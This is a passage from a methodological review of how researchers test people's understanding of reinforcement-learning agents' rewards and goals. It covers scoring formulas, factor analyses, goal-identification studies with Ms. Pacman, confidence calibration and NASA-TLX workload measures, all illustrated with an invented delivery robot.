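The score also depends on the length of the list. If someone picks three of the eight features at random and ranks them at random, the average score is 0.13, so Mira's 0.33 is well above chance. If the list contained only one decoy, random answers would average 0.36, making 0.33 slightly below chance. Feature sub-selection scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if the lists are similar. A longer reward function also changes what the score measures, because rankings make up more of the robot's items. With three features, half of the items are rankings, but with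 ten features, 45 are rankings, or 82%.

Another weakness of free response is that someone has to interpret the answers. If a participant writes that the robot is "careful", one coder might count this as knowing about spills and another might not. Two people should code each answer independently, without knowing which explanation the participant saw, and report how often they agree.

### Problems with the choice and route scores

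A participant can get a score of 0.80 on preference elicitation by guessing. Each question offers two runs, so a guesser gets half the questions right on average, and about one guesser in 18 gets at least eight out of ten. All mistakes also count equally, so choosing a run worth 19 over one worth 20 lowers the score as much as choosing a disastrous run over a perfect one.

Participants can also rank a set of runs, and their ranking can be compared with the reward function's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) does this with its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is based on Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation. When there are no ties, the result is the number of pairs of runs on which the two rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, four runs with rewards of 20, 17, 12 and 8 form six pairs. If a participant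 swaps the top two and ranks the rest correctly, the result is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Random rankings average 0 and a fully reversed ranking gives −1, so the result is easier to interpret than a percentage, though it ignores how much reward separates the runs.

The paper's user study suggests that this coefficient contains information people can't easily get from a reward function alone. Participants had to select reward functions that would improve an agent's policy. When they saw only the reward functions, they succeeded 65% of the time on average, and 55% of them did no better than chance. When they also saw the alignment score, the average rose to 93%. However, participants commonly said that the score alone was not enough.

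A more serious flaw in the best demonstration formula is that adding the same number of points to every run changes a participant's score. Suppose the engineers give the robot 80 extra points for every run. This doesn't change which runs the robot prefers, so it behaves as before and a participant has nothing new to understand. But the best run now earns 100 and Mira's earns 97, so her score rises from 0.85 to 0.97.

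If the best possible reward is negative, the formula gives worse routes higher scores. Many agents receive only a penalty for each step until they finish. If the delivery robot earned −1 per segment and nothing else, its best run would earn −10 and Mira's would earn −13. Her score would be 1 − 3/(−10) = 1.3, higher than the 1 for a perfect route, and it would keep rising as her route got longer. If the best run earned exactly 0, the formula would divide by zero.

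Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use a better version, which measures regret against the distance between the best run and the worst:

BD = 1 − [R(best) − R(human)] / [R(best) − R(worst)]

Adding 80 points to every run now doesn't change the score, because both differences stay the same. The formula also works for negative rewards. It requires a limit on the length of a run, since otherwise the robot could circle the building forever and there would be no worst run. If the delivery robot has to stop after 20 segments, its worst run on the level floor earns −20, and Mira scores 1 − 3/40 = 0.925.

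This score still has a problem, because nobody would draw the worst run on purpose. In a building where the robot could spill something on every segment, the worst run would earn −120 and Mira's route would score 0.98. Almost any sensible route would score near the top, making it hard to tell good explanations from mediocre ones. Replacing the worst run's reward with the average reward of random runs spreads the scores out more. If random driving earned 5 on average, Mira would score 1 − 3/15 = 0.80. A score of 0 would then mean she did no better than random driving, and a negative score would mean she did worse.

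Whichever version a researcher uses, participants who understand the reward may still draw a bad route because they plan badly or don't know about a shortcut. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* describes the same problem when researchers judge a learned reward function by the agent trained on it. With human participants, researchers can reduce the problem by printing the distances and hazards on the map. They can also ask participants what weights they think the reward uses, compute the best route under those weights and compare it with the route each participant drew. If the best route under Mira's weights has 13 segments, as hers does, her route follows from what she believes about the reward. If it has 10, she made a planning error.

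### Feature alignment and policy alignment

Mira did much better on behaviour than on features. Sanneman and Shah (2023) ran an experiment with human participants and a factor analysis to find out how the four measures relate, reported in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (*Computers in Human Behavior*). They identified the two components described earlier, feature alignment and policy alignment. In her thesis, Sanneman adds that the measures are meant to work even when researchers have no direct access to a person's true reward function, as in many real settings.

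A factor analysis starts from the correlations between scores across participants. Suppose the two feature scores correlated at 0.7, the two behavioural scores correlated at 0.6, and each feature score correlated with each behavioural score at only 0.2. Two underlying quantities could reproduce this pattern much better than one could. Researchers have to decide what each quantity represents by looking at what the scores that belong to it have in common.

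A two-component result is a good reason to use more than one test. Knowing the features and predicting the behaviour do not always go together, so a feature test alone could miss a difference in what people can predict, and a behavioural test alone could miss a gap like Mira's.

The result doesn't show why the scores group as they do. Free response and feature sub-selection use the same formula and both ask about features by name, while preference elicitation and best demonstration both involve looking at runs. People might do well on both behavioural tests simply because they are good at reading maps. A behavioural question in words, such as "Will the robot take the ramp if it saves 4 segments?", could test this. If its scores grouped with the other behavioural scores, map reading would be a less likely explanation. The factor analysis also has only two measures for each of its two components,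 and analysts usually prefer at least three.

A factor analysis cannot show that a test covers the whole reward function. If every participant worked on the level floor, the behavioural scores could correlate strongly with each other without measuring what participants know about spills. Finding out whether people with high scores teach, debug or supervise a robot better requires a separate study of those tasks.

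Sanneman and colleagues provide some further evidence that the two kinds of understanding do not always go together. They tested one with a ranking of features by importance and the other with the improved best demonstration. In their first experiment, participants had to cross a five-by-five grid in which each square carried a reward between −1 and +1. The explanation was a heat map that merged the squares into at most eight regions. The maps ranged from low to high distortion, which is the average squared error when one predicts the rewards from the map. The researchers excluded six of the 51 participants for failed attention checks or incomplete answers.

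Scores for both the feature ranking and the demonstration fell as distortion rose, but the feature ranking score followed distortion more closely. This was measured with Spearman's rank correlation, where −1 means that the score always fell when distortion rose. On a grid of random rewards, the correlation was −0.83 for the feature ranking and −0.68 for the demonstration. On a grid where rewards decreased steadily with distance from one square, the correlations were −0.97 and −0.63.

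In a second experiment, participants planned routes to collect samples whose reward depended on their colour. The feature score again correlated significantly with distortion, but the demonstration score did not. Sanneman and colleagues note that the explanations in this experiment were more complicated to display, and conclude that designers must visualise abstractions carefully. People may have learned which features matter without being able to act on that knowledge. A simpler explanation would be that demonstration scores are noisier because they depend on planning as well as understanding.

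### Why the total can mislead

If feature alignment and policy alignment are distinct, adding them together can hide what matters most. Jonas, a second invented participant, names all three features in both feature tests but ranks distance above spills, and scores 0.71 on each test. He finds the choices difficult and gets six out of ten right. His route delivers only two parcels over 11 segments, which earns 9 and gives a BD of 0.45.

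| | FR | FS | PE | BD | F | P | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 1.65 | 2.48 |
| Jonas | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.43 | 1.05 | 2.48 |

Mira and Jonas both have a C of 2.48, but Mira has to learn that spills count, while Jonas needs practice working out what the weights imply for a route. Similarly, if a weights card produced scores like Jonas's and a set of clips produced scores like Mira's, researchers who compared only C would conclude that the two explanation techniques are equally good, even though the clips leave people unaware of a feature.

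Sanneman and Shah weight the scores equally because all four are normalised. But even on a common scale, the scores that vary most have the most influence on the total. In the grid experiment, where the demonstration and feature-ranking scores can both run from 0 to 1, Sanneman and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the first falls by 2.19 for each unit of distortion and the second by 0.92. If one added the two, distortion would change the total mainly through the demonstration score, even though the feature-ranking score followed distortion more closely. The flaws described above make this worse, because 80 meaningless points per run would squeeze the original BD into a narrow band near 1, and differences in the total would then come mainly from the other tests.

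It is therefore better to report all four scores separately and to decide before the study which matters most for the purpose. That would be a behavioural score for the colleague in the corridor and a feature score for the engineer. F and P are safer summaries than C, though even F can hide a difference between what people mention unprompted and what they recognise on a list.

### Choosing questions that expose a missing feature

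Mira's gap stayed hidden in the behavioural tests because of the questions, and a better choice of questions would have revealed it. For a linear reward, the difference in reward between run A and run B is

R(A) − R(B) = w·(n_A − n_B)

where n_A and n_B list how often each feature occurs in the two runs. If both runs contain the same number of spills, the spill weight has no effect on the answer. A question can therefore expose a missing feature only if the runs differ in that feature, and the difference has to be large enough to change which run is better.

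The choice between the corridor and the ramp that saves 4 segments meets both conditions, because someone who ignores spills wrongly picks the ramp. If the ramp saved 8 segments, it would be the better route by 3, so someone who ignores spills would answer correctly even though the runs differ in spills.

Before using a set of questions, a researcher can list the false beliefs that participants might hold and work out how each would affect the answers. Here is such a check for four questions about the delivery robot. In each question, both runs deliver the same parcels, and every ramp causes one spill.

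| What the participant believes | Quieter route adds 3 segments | Ramp saves 1 segment | Ramp saves 4 segments | Ramp saves 6 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real weights | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Spills don't count | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| A spill costs as much as 2 segments | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The robot avoids spills at any cost | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
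| Noise counts as well | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |

Each false belief produces a different pattern of mistakes, so the answers can show what a participant misunderstood as well as how much. Ten questions like the one about the quieter route would detect only the false belief about noise, and everyone else in the table would get full marks.

*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) studies the closely related problem of how a person can efficiently test whether a robot's reward function agrees with their own. It defines a robot that acts rationally on a linear reward as aligned if every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward is also optimal under the person's. One shared optimal policy is not enough. If the robot's reward were zero for everything, every policy would be optimal under it, including the one the person wants, so the robot might do anything.

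With the roles reversed, this gives a standard for explanation studies: whatever a participant considers optimal should be optimal for the robot. Drawing one optimal route doesn't show that a participant meets this standard, because they might think several routes are equally good and draw a right one by luck. Asking participants to mark every route they consider best would reveal any wrong ones.

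The paper also describes the set of weights that count as aligned, called the aligned reward polytope (a region with flat sides), and shows that a person can use it for testing even without direct access to the robot's reward function. Researchers likewise can't read the weights in a participant's head, but they can ask questions whose answers restrict what those weights could be. In the table, anyone who consistently chooses the corridor when the ramp saves 4 segments, and the ramp when it saves 6, must think that avoiding a spill is worth between 4 and 6 extra segments. Questions with savings closer to 5 would narrow this range, but they are only worth adding if the robot will face choices that close.

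Best demonstration needs maps chosen with the same care. On the map with one ramp that saves 4 segments, a participant who ignores spills would take the ramp and earn 19 instead of 20. Her BD under the original formula would be 0.95, so she would appear to understand the reward almost perfectly. A map with three ramps that each save 1 segment is much better for detecting her mistake. She would take all three and earn 30 − 15 − 7 = 8, which gives a BD of 0.40.

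These maps don't have to match the building where the robot works, but the choice of maps affects what the test measures. Nobody can learn the spill weight from clips of the level floor, so asking about ramps puts these clips at a disadvantage to a card that lists the weights. The question is unfair if the robot will never leave the level floor and participants only need to predict its movements there, because they don't need the missing information. If the owner might send the robot to another building, the question is fair and reveals a real weakness in the clips. A test can also favour an explanation it resembles, whatever people have understood.

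Asking several questions about each feature and scoring each feature separately also helps. A participant who guesses has a one in two chance of passing a single question about spills, but only a one in eight chance of passing all three. If Mira answered seven questions about parcels and distance correctly and three about spills wrongly, her PE would be 0.70, and a researcher might blame the mistakes on carelessness. Separate scores of 7 out of 7 and 0 out of 3 would point to spills as the feature she had missed.

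## Testing whether people can predict an agent's actions or name its goal

Researchers can also test an explanation by asking people what the agent will do next, what it is trying to achieve, or what would make it act differently. The right answers come from running the agent or from the reward its designers chose, so these tests work even when the reward function is a neural network with no features to name. Gyevnar and Towers catalogued such tests, with five measures for debugging and three for teaming. All are meant to capture actionability, broadly defined as whether an explanation changes what people do. Towers and colleagues later defined actionability more narrowly, as users' ability to act on an explanation or use it to answer a question. The narrower definition fits the debugging tests better.

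### What each test can reveal

An explanation that contains the answer to a test question will do well without anyone understanding it. Each test therefore suits some explanations and not others:

| Test | A question about the delivery robot | Explanations it can't fairly judge |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will it take the ramp or the corridor? | Any that state or show the next action |
| Goal | Did its designers train it to deliver parcels, avoid spills or save battery? | Any that state the goal, such as the full list of weights |
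| Sub-goal | Is it heading for the mailroom, a desk or its dock? | Any that name its current destination |
| Counterfactual change | What would make it take the ramp? | Counterfactual explanations |
| Time taken | How long does a participant need for any of these questions? | Videos, which take a fixed time to watch |
| Task completion (teams) | How many parcels do the robot and a colleague deliver together? | Explanations designed for debugging |
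| Conflict (teams) | How often do the two block each other's way? | Explanations designed for debugging |

The entries for next action, goal and counterfactual change follow Gyevnar and Towers. The others are inferences from what each test measures.

Next-action prediction is the easiest test to set up, because researchers only have to record what the agent does in some situations. However, most actions reveal little about the reward. The delivery robot's spill weight, for example, only affects what it does at places like the ramp. Gyevnar and Towers add that people can often guess the next action, and that single actions explain little about an agent that takes thousands of them to reach a goal. They suggest also asking for the next several actions, or for the worst action available. Researchers still use the basic version. In *ReShap* (2026), for instance, participants use a readable version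 of an agent's policy to work out what it would do in an Atari game.

For goal prediction, researchers write several reward functions for the same environment, train one agent on each and describe every goal in plain words. Participants see a situation and an explanation, then pick the agent's goal from the list. This is the most direct test in the catalogue of whether people understand the reward, but how much it reveals depends on how similar the listed goals are. Participants can easily tell a robot that delivers parcels from one that patrols the building, but they need an explanation that includes the ramp to tell a spill weight of −5 from one of −2. The test is also unsuitable for the three-line card, because anyone who can read the card can match it to a goal. Goal prediction is therefore useful for comparing policy-space techniques with each other, but it can't show whether they are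 better than a list of weights.

In sub-goal prediction, participants predict what the agent is trying to achieve between its next action and its final goal. An explanation can include that action and the final goal without revealing the answer, so this measure suits more explanation techniques. Researchers have to label situations by hand because Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal. A sub-goal also doesn't have to be part of the reward. The delivery robot may head for its dock to recharge even though its reward doesn't include charging, and a participant who predicts this has learned about its plan.

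Questions about counterfactual changes come closest to measuring a weight. For instance, asking how many segments a ramp must save before the robot takes it is asking how the reward trades spills against distance. However, checking whether an answer is the smallest possible change can take a lot of computing. The test also favours policies such as decision trees, because people can trace a changed situation through the tree by hand.

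Time taken is easy to record alongside any other test, but it is noisy, and a participant who believes a false explanation can answer quickly. The team measures are close to real use but reveal little about the reward, because a team can do well without any explanation. They are still necessary when teamwork is the purpose. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) cites an argument that neither people's ratings nor tests of their mental models (their ideas of how a system works) predict how well an explanation helps a team.

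### Naming the goal of a Ms. Pacman agent

Towers and colleagues carried out a goal prediction study, which they call goal identification, with the arcade game Ms. Pacman. The player moves through a maze eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The researchers trained four agents on different rewards:

- Eat dots: +1 for each dot.
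- Eat energy pills and ghosts: +1 for each energy pill and each blue ghost.
- Survive: +0.5 for every time step without losing a life.
- Lose a life: −0.5 for every time step alive, so that the agent does best by dying quickly.

The researchers compared four explanation techniques. The similar-situation video shows what the agent did from a similar point in its training. The reward forecast charts the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 time steps and summarises them in words. The next-action text describes only what the agent will do next, and the saliency map highlights the parts of the screen that most influence that action.

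The study had 100 online participants, who each answered four questions per technique, or 16 in all. Twenty game situations, four agents and four techniques made 320 questions, and five people answered each one. There were four goals to choose from, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Participants rated their confidence in every answer on a five-point scale. After each technique, they rated their overall confidence, how easy it was to identify the goal, and how well they understood it.

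| | Similar-situation video | Reward forecast | Next-action text | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 53.0% | 34.9% | 28.7% | 22.5% |
| Participants with 3 or 4 right out of 4 | 44 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Average rating: confidence | 3.48 | 2.94 | 3.25 | 2.98 |
| Average rating: ease | 3.23 | 2.61 | 3.06 | 2.72 |
| Average rating: understanding | 3.56 | 3.01 | 3.50 | 3.23 |
| Correct when "very confident" | 60.3% of 58 | 35.5% of 31 | 20.8% of 48 | 24.4% of 45 |

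Participants did no better with the next-action text or the saliency map than they would have by guessing. If 100 people guess four times each, they will usually get between 83 and 117 answers right in total. Participants got 115 right with the text and 91 with the map. About 5 in 100 guessers would get three or four right, and 5 participants did so with the map.

Participants who saw the reward forecast clearly did better than guessing at naming the agent's goal, but most of this advantage came from one goal. They were right 50.5% of the time for the agent that tries to lose a life and about 30% of the time, on average, for the other three. Overall, they gave roughly 40 more correct answers than guessing would produce, and about 26 of these were for the lose-a-life agent. Only this agent had negative rewards, so participants could recognise it by the minus sign. For the other agents, they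 may have learned nothing from the forecast beyond the sign, since someone who saw positive rewards could rule out losing a life and get 33% by guessing among the remaining goals. The minus sign also depended on how the researchers happened to write the reward. Giving the agent +1 for losing a life and discounting later rewards would also encourage it to die quickly, but the forecast would then show a positive number.

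When participants watched videos of the dot-eating agent, 46 chose energy pills and ghosts and only 41 chose dots. Behaviour alone doesn't settle which reward an agent has, since an agent whose goal is to eat dots also eats energy pills on its way and uses them to stay alive. For the agent that tries to lose a life, 45 answers were right, but 28 participants chose energy pills and ghosts, perhaps because running towards a ghost looks much the same whether the agent is trying to eat it or be eaten.

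Some of the higher scores for individual goals also reflect participants' preference for certain answers. With videos, participants did best on the agent that eats energy pills and ghosts, at 69.3%, but they chose that goal at least 143 times out of 400. With the next-action text, they identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, well above 25%. But they answered "survive" 144 times out of 400, so someone who gave answers in the same proportions without looking at the text would have identified that agent about 36% of the time. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots, and call for more research. Researchers who report accuracy for each goal should also report how often participants chose it.

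With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues conclude that the parts of the screen that matter for a goal are different for people and neural networks. They may be right, but this result is weak evidence for their conclusion, because random answers would produce the same result about one time in three.

Towers and colleagues list four changes they would make. They would describe the survey and the explanations better, because some participants were confused. This confusion probably hurt the reward forecast most, as it requires some idea of what a reward is and how an agent pursues it. They would also ask more questions per technique and add attention checks. The lack of checks may explain why participants who took longer overall were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.325). Finally, they would train stronger agents. Theirs sometimes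 made moves that didn't serve their goal, which created the same problem as the clumsy delivery robot.

The choice of participants also limits the conclusions. The test imitates debugging, but Towers and colleagues recruited members of the public, and a developer might find a reward forecast much more useful. Prior knowledge of AI and of the game, together with age, gender and education, accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy, and the study found that none of these predicted performance. This is weak evidence about professional developers, whom the study did not set out to recruit.

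### Confidence and ratings against accuracy

Participants' ratings ranked the techniques differently than accuracy did. The reward forecast came second in accuracy but last on all three ratings. The video and the next-action text had similar ratings for understanding (3.56 and 3.50), although their accuracy differed by 24 percentage points. A researcher who had only these ratings would have chosen the most accurate technique, but would have ranked a technique no better than guessing above the reward forecast.

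With the video, answers given with more confidence were more often right: 31% when participants were unconfident, 49% when neutral, 56% when confident and 60% when very confident. (They marked only five answers "very unconfident", too few to interpret.) With the next-action text, accuracy stayed between 28% and 30% from "unconfident" to "confident", then fell to 20.8% for "very confident". Towers and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell as confidence rose, but it is safer to say that confidence did not predict accuracy, because the 20.8% represents 10 right answers out of 48, and guessing would give 12. This is still a serious problem, because participants were confident or very confident about 220 of their 400 answers with the next-action text, and only about 28% of these were right.

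There appears to be no replication of the goal identification study, but recent studies of other AI systems have found similar gaps between confidence and accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted a language model's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with the model's explanations of itself. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy only went from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. Seeing the answer improved participants' accuracy but not their confidence. Adding the explanation raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

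In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants were more accurate when they were more confident. The relationship was stronger for questions based on census data than for questions about students, and there was no evidence that the type of explanation made a substantial difference. Researchers therefore can't assume that confidence will track accuracy on one task because it did on another.

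### Two earlier studies of agents' priorities

Septon and colleagues had asked a narrower question about goals. Participants compared two parts of an agent's reward at a time, such as eating normal pills and eating power pills in Pacman, and said which one the agent prioritized or whether it gave both equal priority. (Towers and colleagues incorrectly describe this task as choosing the better of two agents.) After exclusions, the study had 127 participants in a simulated highway version and 159 in a Pacman version.

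Reward decomposition bars improved accuracy in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS clips beat clips of frequent moments only in Pacman, and combining HIGHLIGHTS with the bars was no better overall than using bars for frequent moments. The combination may have helped when priorities were close. One highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants ranked these two correctly 55% of the time with bars for HIGHLIGHTS moments and 44% with bars for frequent moments, but only 26% with HIGHLIGHTS clips and 18% with clips of frequent moments. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33% of the time, so the clips may have misled people. A car that changes lanes to go faster could easily look like one that prioritises changing lanes. The groups were small, though, so these percentages have wide margins of error.

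Septon and colleagues concede that the bars may have suited the task too well. The questions asked which type of reward mattered more, which is close to what the bars display. In Pacman, the bars also showed participants some of the evidence used to set the correct answers. The researchers had decided what each agent preferred by watching its actions and its Q-values, and the bars chart Q-values.

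*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) tested altered game images that showed how a scene would have to differ for the agent to choose another action, for instance with a ghost removed. For each of three Pacman agents, participants saw five important moments and selected up to two objects they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy. They scored a point if they selected the right object and no other, though they could always include Pacman. The average score out of 3 was 0.8 without altered images, 1.18 with images made by an older method and 1.65 with images made by the new one. Picking one object other than Pacman at random would give an average of 0.6.

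The new images helped people even though many did not produce the action they were meant to. When Huber and colleagues fed such images back to the Pacman agents, 46% to 59% produced the intended action, compared with 20% to 28% for the older method. People may need only a rough idea of what an agent reacts to in order to name one important object. Part of the gain could also come from how participants were excluded. Huber and colleagues removed people who never looked at the altered images, which could only affect the groups that had them. Of the 30 people recruited for the new method, 23 remained, while the control group kept all 30.

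This test measures people's understanding of an agent's strategy more than their understanding of its reward. One agent earned a point for each step it survived, and the right answer for it was "ghosts". Ghosts aren't part of its reward, but they affect how much it earns because they end the game. A participant could score full marks and still think the designers had written a penalty for touching ghosts.

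A second task shows that a correct answer of this kind may be of little practical use. Participants chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, either to score more points or to survive longer. Neither kind of altered image improved their choices. Huber and colleagues explain that choosing well also requires knowing the game. The agent that avoided ghosts survived about 6,490 steps on average but scored 944 points, while the agent that hunted blue ghosts survived about 708 steps and scored 2,036. A participant who understood both strategies but assumed that surviving longer earns more points would therefore choose the wrong agent for scoring.

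In all three studies, people's ratings failed to follow their accuracy, but only Towers and colleagues provide direct evidence of overconfidence. They claim that the two earlier studies also found that people perform poorly despite high confidence, and that self-reports correlate weakly or not at all with accuracy. The earlier results support only part of this. Septon and colleagues collected confidence ratings, which were above the middle of the scale, but they compared group averages and didn't report whether a person's confidence correlated with accuracy. Their bars also improved performance, in Pacman by a wide margin. Huber and colleagues reported satisfaction but not confidence, so their study can't show overconfidence. Satisfaction didn't rise with understanding, and the control group, which understood least, was significantly more satisfied than the group with the older images (3.77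 versus 3.20 out of 5).

### What self-reports are good for

Both earlier studies adapted their satisfaction questions from a scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). The paper distinguishes the goodness of an explanation, which independent researchers judge with a checklist, from satisfaction, which users report after working with the system. It defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand. One item is "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works is satisfying", and others cover sufficient detail, completeness, usefulness for the user's goals and knowing when to trust the system. Hoffman and colleagues did not intend the scale to replace tests of understanding, and they recommend also measuring mental models, trust and performance.

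There is little evidence that the scale distinguishes good explanations from bad ones. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each item was essential or useful, and most items passed. Answers to the items were also consistent with each other, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 (1 would be perfect agreement), but answers can be consistent even when the items measure the wrong thing. Eight volunteers then rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. Even if people can spot these flaws in a text about cruise control, they have no way to tell that the false card on the delivery robot is wrong.

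Gyevnar and Towers also warn that ratings can change with the wording of the questions and with who answers them. Researchers still give ratings a lot of weight. In *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, participants rated how well explanations of game-playing agents helped them understand, how satisfying the explanations were and whether they contained enough information. One type of explanation averaged between 4.38 and 4.63, and the paper concludes that participants found it highly effective. That is a fair report of what participants thought, but given the Ms. Pacman results, it isn't evidence that they could name an agent's goal.

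Gyevnar and Towers still want researchers to ask participants for ratings and comments. Ratings show which explanation people prefer and may be willing to use, and an accurate explanation doesn't help if nobody uses it. Comments can also reveal faults that are easy to fix. Some of Huber and colleagues' participants complained about visual errors in the altered images, and one wrote that the images would have worked better with fewer errors. Without these comments, the low satisfaction scores would be hard to explain.

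Self-reports are worth keeping mainly because researchers can compare them with how accurately people predict the agent's actions or name its goal. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should raise trust and satisfaction only where this is justified. If the delivery robot's reward function fails to penalise spills, a good explanation should make its owner trust the robot less. The target should therefore be good calibration, meaning that people's confidence matches their accuracy, rather than a high average rating.

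A five-point scale can show whether confidence rises with accuracy, but it can't measure calibration exactly, because a label like "confident" doesn't correspond to a known percentage. Asking participants how likely they are to be right, from 0% to 100%, solves this. If they give 50 answers about the delivery robot with 80% confidence and 30 of them (60%) are correct, they are overconfident by 20 percentage points.

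This gap isn't enough by itself, because someone who guesses among four goals and always says 25% is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The 50 answers above score (30 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64)/50 = 0.28. The participants would have scored 0.24 if they had said 60% each time. They would have scored 0.02 if they had said 90% for the right answers and 20% for the wrong ones, and a supervisor could then have used their confidence to decide which answers to check.

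## Measuring mental effort alongside understanding

Two explanations can lead to equally accurate answers even though one takes far more effort to read. The extra effort matters much more to a colleague who meets the delivery robot while carrying a tray than to an engineer who has the whole afternoon to find a fault. Researchers call this effort mental workload, which Sanneman and colleagues define as the relationship between the mental resources a task demands and those a person has available. The same explanation card can therefore impose a higher workload during a phone call than at a quiet desk.

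Sanneman and colleagues review studies with mixed findings on how explanations affect workload. Some found that explanations reduced it by giving people information they needed, some found an increase, and others found little effect. Researchers therefore have to measure workload for each technique they compare.

Some mental effort is useful. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three kinds of load. Intrinsic load is the effort of solving the problem itself, such as weighing a spill against 4 corridor segments. Germane load is the effort of learning what an explanation contains and applying it. Extraneous load is effort that doesn't help, such as searching a dozen bars for the two that differ. Designers want to reduce extraneous load, but a questionnaire about effort doesn't separate it from the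 other two, so a high workload score alone doesn't prove that an explanation is bad.

### Ratings on the NASA-TLX

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is one of the most widely used measures of workload. After a task, participants rate six things on 21-point scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, success and frustration. Researchers usually convert each rating to a number from 0 to 100. A low number for success means the participant felt successful.

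In the original scoring method, participants also go through all 15 possible pairs of these dimensions and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a dimension becomes its weight. Many researchers skip this step and average the six ratings, which gives the "raw" score. Suppose Mira, the invented participant from earlier, has just studied a chart of the delivery robot's decomposition bars:

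| Dimension | Rating | Times chosen | Rating × times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Temporal demand | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Success | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 240 | 15 | 805 |

Her raw score is 240/6 = 40 and her weighted score is 805/15 ≈ 54. Much of the difference comes from physical demand, which has little to do with reading a chart but makes up a sixth of the raw score. Totals from two studies are comparable only if both used the same method.

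The ratings are opinions, and people differ in what they call demanding. The success rating is also a problem in explanation studies because it overlaps with understanding. If Mira believes she did badly, her workload score rises even if she hardly tried, and such beliefs can be very unreliable, as the Ms. Pacman study showed. Reporting mental demand separately avoids this problem. So does a single-question scale, but Anderson and colleagues point out that it can't separate the different burdens participants experience.

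What people rate also depends on when and how researchers ask. Directly after a scenario, Sanneman and colleagues asked how mentally demanding it was to understand the values in that scenario. Anderson and colleagues gave participants the questionnaire once, near the end of a session of about two hours, so the ratings also covered playing through a game and writing dozens of answers.

### Secondary tasks, time and bodily signs

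Researchers can also give participants a second task and measure how much worse they do on it. For example, participants might have to press a key whenever they hear a tone while studying an explanation of the delivery robot. If people with the three-line card respond to 19 out of 20 tones and people with the bars respond to 15, the bars probably take more attention.

This method doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but participants may neglect the explanation to keep up with the tones, so researchers also have to compare how well they understood it. According to the multiple resource model, which Sanneman and colleagues recommend for designing explanations, people have several independent pools of mental resources, and seeing and hearing can draw on different ones. Tones might therefore hardly interfere with reading a chart, and a researcher could underestimate the effort it takes. A second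 task on the screen would be more sensitive to that effort.

Time is the easiest measure to collect, but a participant may take long because she is confused or interested, and may finish quickly because she has given up. Time limits also hide differences between slow participants. Anderson and colleagues allowed 12 minutes for the first of 14 decisions and 8 minutes for each of the others, so on the later decisions a participant who needed more than 8 minutes would look no slower than one who needed exactly 8.

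Heart rate, skin measurements and eye movements can also indicate workload. Sanneman and colleagues note that these measures are more invasive and difficult to use outside experiments, and Anderson and colleagues decided against eye tracking because it would have been too costly with 124 participants. For an online study, the NASA-TLX and time are usually enough. A secondary task is worth adding if the real users will be busy with something else. This may be relevant to work like Boyer, Robinson and colleagues' (2026). *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* compares explanations on workload, performance, trust, situation awareness and preference.

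### When two explanations overload people

The 124-participant experiment by Anderson and colleagues, mentioned earlier, compared saliency maps and decomposition bars. Participants, none of whom had studied computer science or taken a course in AI, followed an agent that controlled a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of the 14 decisions, they predicted which object the agent would attack. They then saw what it did, with maps, bars, both or no explanation, depending on their group. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions against the principles it was built on.

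People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than people who saw none. The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent, which had learned to expect penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight participants noticed, and all eight had seen the bars.

But participants who had the bars, with or without the maps, rated mental demand higher than participants who had only the maps (p = 0.007). The difference was about half a standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.54). Anderson and colleagues did not include the group without explanations in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much effort the bars added to the game itself.

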